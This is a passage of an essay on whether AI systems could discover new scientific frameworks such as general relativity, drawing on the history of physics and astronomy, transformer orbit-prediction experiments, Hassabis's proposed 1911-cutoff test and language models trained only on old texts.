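where both lengths are in bits. Vulcan adds a few numbers to the theory, whereas general relativity adds a whole new geometry, and either one removes the same tiny error. On this measure Vulcan wins easily. The evidence that would have changed the result, such as Arthur Eddington's 1919 measurement of starlight bending near the Sun, came after Einstein had finished.

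This argument overlooks that a bad prediction is only one sign that something is wrong with a theory. Einstein was worried about a contradiction between Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly over any distance, and his own 1905 theory of special relativity, in which no influence can travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could find such a contradiction in the literature, much as it finds a bug in code, and a developer could reward a model for removing it.

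That reward would have narrowed the choice of theory but not settled it. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published theories of gravity that respected special relativity and left space flat. These theories were simpler than Einstein's but wrong. A weaker form of Zahavy's conclusion therefore still holds. A model could have identified the need for a new theory of gravity, but it could not have determined which one to choose from the data or by logic.

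### Whether the jump needs a body

In 1907 Einstein realized that a man falling off a roof wouldn't feel his own weight. He later imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor catches up with them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, just as they would on Earth. Since the physicist can't tell from inside the box whether he is accelerating or standing in a gravitational field, Einstein made it an axiom that gravity and acceleration are equivalent.

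Zahavy believes that Einstein reached his idea by simulating physical sensations, which a text-only system cannot do. He puts his hopes in world models, AI systems that simulate an environment. Google DeepMind's Genie, for instance, lets an agent act inside the simulation, so a future version might let the agent cut the elevator's cable and see what happens.

Having a body is clearly not enough to come up with general relativity, since everyone has experienced falling and only Einstein thought of the theory. It may not be necessary either. The crucial fact, that all objects fall at the same rate, had been in books since Galileo. By Einstein's time Loránd Eötvös had confirmed it to about one part in a billion, and Newton's theory gave no reason for it. A reader with no experience of falling could still have noticed that this very exact coincidence was unexplained.

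*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) similarly concludes that a body may help with some jumps but doesn't seem necessary for all. It cites an exception that Farmer, another participant in the debate, calls identity abduction: recognising that two separately developed structures are the same. Einstein's axiom could almost be an example, because the same equation describes falling objects in the box and on Earth. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) also disputes the need for physical experience.

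The historical evidence for Zahavy's view is thin. Besides Einstein, The Decoder mentions Archimedes in his bath, which is probably a legend. Zahavy adds Kepler's belief that the Sun belonged at the centre and Karl Marx's anger about capitalism, but those are convictions rather than sensations. Quantum mechanics, the other major new framework of twentieth-century physics, fits his view badly. Planck introduced fixed amounts of energy to make a formula work, and Werner Heisenberg started in 1925 by leaving out electron orbits, which nobody could observe.

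It is also unclear how much a simulator would have helped Einstein. A simulator built on Newton's physics would show objects falling the same way in both boxes. But Einstein's boldest step was to assume that the equivalence holds for everything, including light, and such a simulator would have given him no evidence about whether that was true.

Zahavy limits the argument about bodies to the physical sciences. In mathematics, he says, the "landscape of formal systems" takes the place of the physical world. A language model can explore that landscape without a body, so this part of his argument doesn't rule out a model forming a new mathematical concept.

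### Better predictions without a simpler theory

In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, an essay for Asimov Press, Djajadikerta reaches a similar conclusion without an argument about bodies. He argues that a system trained to predict gets better at predicting with the concepts already in its data, while a new framework replaces those concepts with simpler ones that apply more widely. In the nineteenth century, physicists had a separate law for each electrical and magnetic effect, until James Clerk Maxwell replaced these laws with a few equations. A machine that perfectly predicted every known measurement would have been as accurate as those equations, but it wouldn't have given anyone a reason to look for radio waves.

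His best example is William Farr's 1849 finding that cholera deaths in London fell sharply with height above the Thames. Farr blamed bad air that collected in low places. The pattern was real, but it arose because the low districts were close to contaminated river water. An AI system trained on Farr's records could have predicted which streets the next outbreak would hit hardest, but it couldn't have discovered a waterborne microbe, because the records didn't include microbes as a variable.

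This is true, but no person could have discovered the microbe from those records either. John Snow and Robert Koch succeeded by collecting different data. Snow made the case that water carried the disease by finding out which company supplied each house, and Koch used a microscope. Djajadikerta's argument therefore applies to systems that learn from a fixed table, and much less to an agent that can read research in other fields and ask for new measurements. It is an open question whether such an agent would know which measurements to ask for.

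Djajadikerta also worries about how AI systems judge their own ideas. The easiest check is whether an idea agrees with existing science, the check a new framework is most likely to fail. He fears a "hypernormal science" of ever better predictions and fewer new questions. As an early sign, he cites a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but together studied a range of topics about 5% narrower. But AI needs data, so scientists may use it most in fields that were already crowded.

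Some developers have tried rewarding simplicity instead. The program AI Feynman found all 100 equations in a test drawn from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software had found 71. But people had chosen the variables and already knew the equations. Simplicity can also mislead. J. J. Thomson's simple model of the atom, a positive sphere with electrons scattered through it, fitted what physicists then knew but was wrong.

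Sometimes no available score can identify which theory will prevail. Hendrik Lorentz explained the failure to detect the ether, the supposed carrier of light waves, by assuming that moving objects shrink. Einstein dropped the ether. At first both theories accounted for the experiments about equally well, but physicists came to prefer Einstein's because it led to further results, such as E = mc².

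### When the better theory predicts worse

Astronomy is a harder case, because scoring theories by their accuracy would have favoured the wrong one. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026, Tao said that Copernicus's system, in which the planets moved in circles around the Sun, was much simpler than Ptolemy's but also much less accurate. Astronomers had spent more than a thousand years adding corrections to Ptolemy's system. (Some historians think the two were about equally accurate, in which case accuracy still gave no reason to switch.) Copernicus published in 1543, but the Sun-centred system did not become clearly more accurate until Kepler introduced elliptical orbits in 1609. A program that kept only the most accurate theory would have discarded Copernicus's system before Kepler could improve it.

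A sound test can also give the wrong result. In the third century BC, Aristarchus put the Sun at the centre. Other Greeks objected that the stars should then appear to shift as the Earth moves. They do, but they are so far away that nobody measured the shift until 1838.

A wrong theory can pass tests too. Kepler found his third law, which relates a planet's year to its distance from the Sun, from only six planets. Johann Bode later promoted a rule for the distances themselves, counting the Earth's as 1:

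distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n

Venus has n = 0, the Earth 1 and Mars 2. The rule left a gap at n = 3 and gave 19.6 for a planet beyond Saturn. Astronomers then found Uranus at 19.2 and the dwarf planet Ceres at 2.8, exactly in the gap. Most verifiers would rate a rule highly after two successful predictions. But the rule put Neptune at 38.8, and it is at 30.1. Astronomers now regard the rule as a coincidence. Kepler's law works for Neptune as well as it does for the other planets.

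This is a problem for any system that repeatedly generates and checks ideas, because the reward for a new framework may arrive a century late, and an early reward may push the search the wrong way. Tao adds that an idea's value depends partly on what later scientists do with it. He therefore thinks models may never be able to learn to judge new frameworks by reinforcement, as they can with "much more localized problems".

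One answer is to keep more theories under consideration. AlphaEvolve already stores some unusual programs as well as the best ones. A reader who commented on Patel's *More open questions* suggests that AI systems could go much further. People drop strange theories because of social pressure and because nobody has time for them all. AI systems could work out even the unlikely ones until only a measurement was missing, queue that measurement, and adjust each theory's probability as results came in. Astronomers would still have had to wait for better telescopes to see the stars shift, but Aristarchus's idea would have kept some probability in the meantime.

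*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) analyzes the trade-off between discoveries and false claims mathematically. It starts from Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's theory of why models make things up. Under that theory's assumptions, a statement missing from the training data is almost certainly false, so discovery would be practically impossible. The paper replaces these assumptions with a "discovery frontier", a set of conjectures that the data make more likely than noise but do not settle. Discoveries and false claims both come from this set, and the paper derives a limit on the ratio between them. For example, if one frontier conjecture in a hundred is true and the model can't tell which, it will make 99 false claims for each discovery, and someone will have to decide which conjectures are worth testing.

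### A model that learned the orbits but not the force

Kepler's laws describe how planets move, and Newton's law of gravity explains why. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that can do Kepler's job also learns what Newton added:

1. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded where the planets were at regular intervals.
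2. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next positions. It had 109 million parameters and saw only coordinates, each as one of 7,000 tokens.
3. They trained it a little further to give the force on a planet instead of its position. A learner that already had the concept of force should need few examples for this.
4. They ran symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the model's answers.

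The model predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction explains) above 0.9999, but its force predictions were poor. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

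Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relied on many rules of thumb instead of one law. Similarly, they found that models that predicted legal moves in the board game Othello often represented the board incorrectly, but just well enough to list the right moves.

There are good objections to the orbit result. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, a coincidence that struck Einstein. The positions therefore carried little information about the planet's mass, which the model needed to calculate the force and the comparison model was given. The missing mass can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas leave out distance as well. The strange formulas may also be what symbolic regression produces when the answers are mostly noise. Djajadikerta overstates the result when he says the model "acquired no representation of gravity", because the experiment tested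 how the model learned a new task, not everything stored inside it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the model's design. When each coordinate is one of 7,000 separate tokens, the model starts without the information that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001. They examined Vafa and colleagues' trained model and found that the map of space it had learned was too rough for calculating distances. They then trained new models on ordinary numbers, added noise to make the models robust, and varied how many past positions a model could use. Inside these models, they looked for the quantities that describe an ellipse and for the force. The table gives the R² for each, where 1 is a perfect match.

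| Past positions the model could see | Quantities describing the ellipse | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The model fitted an ellipse and followed it, as Kepler did, when it had many past positions to work from. With only two, it calculated the force, as Newton did. The same type of network can therefore learn either description.

The second result is less surprising than it looks. For short time steps,

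next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A model given two positions has everything on the right-hand side except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. It can't predict well without calculating the force in some form. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that two are enough under Newton's laws, so part of the discovery came from them. They also acknowledge that they had to know what to look for inside the model, which never output a law.

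Their most important finding for this debate is that the models with the long view made better predictions. Training that rewarded accuracy alone would have selected Kepler's description over Newton's, as Djajadikerta's argument implies.

Neither experiment shows what a large language model can do, because the models tested were tiny and trained only on numbers. Even Kepler, with decades of work and the best data available, didn't find the law of gravity. The results matter more for models that companies and laboratories train on data from one science, such as biology. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

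### Hassabis's test

A large language model can't rediscover relativity, because it has read about it. To get round this, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* traces the proposal to an interview with Varun Mayya at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore on 17 February 2026.

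In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis asked whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, or invented Go instead of just playing it. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports his view that AI would have to propose groundbreaking conjectures, not just solve one.

A cutoff at the end of 1911 is an odd choice for testing Zahavy's claim, because Einstein had published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in a 1907 review article. In June 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model trained on everything up to the cutoff would therefore have read about this jump. It would still have to find the right geometry and equations. That would be astonishing, but Zahavy already thinks a model could plausibly do that part. To test whether a model could make the jump itself,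 researchers would have to end the training text in 1906.

### Models that have read only old texts

Several groups have trained language models on historical text alone. In 2025 Daniel Göttlich, Hans-Joachim Voth and colleagues presented Ranke-4B, a family of models whose knowledge stops at dates between 1913 and 1946. They built the models for historians to question, not to look for discoveries. In 2026 Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum theory and relativity. The same year Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1931.

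| Model | Parameters | Tokens of training text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| Hla's model | about 3 billion | about 20 billion |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion |

Hla's experiment is the closest to Hassabis's test. When he gave his model observations from landmark experiments, it sometimes answered that light comes in definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region. He described these answers as glimpses of intuition but thought the model was too small for real reasoning. Supplying those observations also weakens the result, because physicists in 1900 had hundreds of puzzling observations to consider, and picking out the few that mattered solves much of the problem. A small model that produces many answers will also occasionally produce one that sounds right, and a reader who knows modern physics will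 notice it.

Levine and colleagues tested talkie on computer programming, which didn't exist in 1930. After seeing a few example programs, it could write some very simple ones. In one case it changed a plus to a minus, which turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it. So a model can pick up a concept that its training data lack if someone shows it examples. Learning a concept this way is useful but much easier than inventing it.

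Leakage is hard to prevent because old books come with modern introductions and libraries get dates wrong. Levine and colleagues found that talkie contained some information about the Second World War and its aftermath. They had also used a present-day model to judge talkie's answers in a later stage of training, which can introduce modern ideas too. A single modern encyclopedia article in the training data could invalidate a test of whether a model can arrive at relativity.

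Even a historical model with no later text in its training data would probably be too weak at physics to find general relativity. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens of text per parameter, and talkie has the same ratio. Developers who keep to that ratio can't make a historical model much larger unless they find more old text, whereas modern models learn from trillions of tokens. A model of that size with no further training is bad at physics of any kind, so if it failed, we couldn't tell whether it lacked originality or just couldn't do the calculations.

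Reinforcement learning might help to show whether a historical model fails to form a new concept because it is weak at physics or because it cannot form concepts that its training data lack. Old textbooks and examination papers contain thousands of physics problems with known answers, so developers could train the model on those without exposing it to later discoveries. If it became as good at the physics of 1906 as a strong student of that year and still never questioned Newton, sceptics would have much better evidence that models cannot form such concepts.

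### How often people replace a framework

Most scientists would fail Hassabis's test too. Thousands of physicists could read the same journals as Einstein, and nearly all of them spent their careers applying the theories they had learned. The test is therefore too strict as a definition of general intelligence, but it is still a fair test of whether a model can produce a new framework.

The rarity also means that a fair test needs many attempts. Suppose one capable physicist in 5,000 would have found the theory. If each attempt by a model had the same chance of success, 100 independent attempts would all fail about 98% of the time. Researchers would have to run many thousands, and copies of one model may be less varied than thousands of people with different teachers and interests.

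Sceptics can reply that models have already had far more chances than that, since hundreds of millions of people use them and they were trained on more text than any physicist has read. Patel's puzzle about new connections thus applies to new frameworks too. But hardly any of those users ask for a new framework. If a chatbot did propose a good one, it would sound like the many amateurs who believe they have refuted Einstein, so such an idea could already be in somebody's chat history, unnoticed.

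The long delays in astronomy also limit what sceptics can conclude from the lack of a confirmed example. Ten years after Copernicus published, astronomers still had no measurement that showed he was right, and models have been solving well-known open problems for less than a year.
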